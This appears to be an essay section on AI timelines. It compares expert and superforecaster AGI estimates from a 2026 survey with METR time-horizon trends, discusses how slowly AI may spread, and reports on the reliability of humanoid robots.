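How soon AI can automate open-ended research affects when other work is automated. Karpathy expects useful AI agents to take about a decade, based on 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that the next decade won't resemble the last one, because investment is far larger and AI already speeds up AI research. Agents that can do the engineering but can't choose a good experiment would still speed up research, but researchers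 would still be needed, so the acceleration might be smaller than Mowshowitz expects.

Even very capable AI could spread slowly. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it spreads. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". Driving is a poor example of their point, because Waymo grew slowly even in Arizona and Texas, where the law allowed it to expand faster. Software agents could be a better test, since companies can now buy capable ones without waiting for a permit.

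### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The definition excludes physical occupations such as driving and carpentry, so a system could meet it without being able to move around in the physical world, and Brooks's lower bound doesn't apply.

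The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s.

These dates are distant even though the definition excludes physical work. One reason may be that the definition covers "every" occupation, so the last one that AI masters sets the date. For most occupations, no program can grade the results. Someone could expect AI to do nearly all programming by 2030 and still agree with the panel about 2050 without contradiction.

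The panel has been too cautious about tasks that a program can grade. Its median expert expected the longest 80% horizon on METR's tests to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Claude Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of that figure before the survey closed.

The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, and superforecasters gave 2028. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. METR may be unable to confirm this, because that horizon corresponds to about 40 hours at 50% success, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

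Forecasters who start from METR's trend tend to focus on software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines than before. The model it updates used METR's time horizons to estimate when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The trend is a sensible basis for that estimate, but a weaker guide to occupations in which people disagree about what good work looks like.

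Driving remains the best precedent for automating physical jobs, because no other physical task with such high stakes has as long a public record. Robots have so far made surprising progress but remain unreliable. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the failure rate in its title. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the designer of a set of tasks that robots could do within months. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but the robots learned to do both by sight, from more demonstrations. They still failed at such tasks about half the time, so they had not yet reached 90% reliability, the first of Karpathy's nines.
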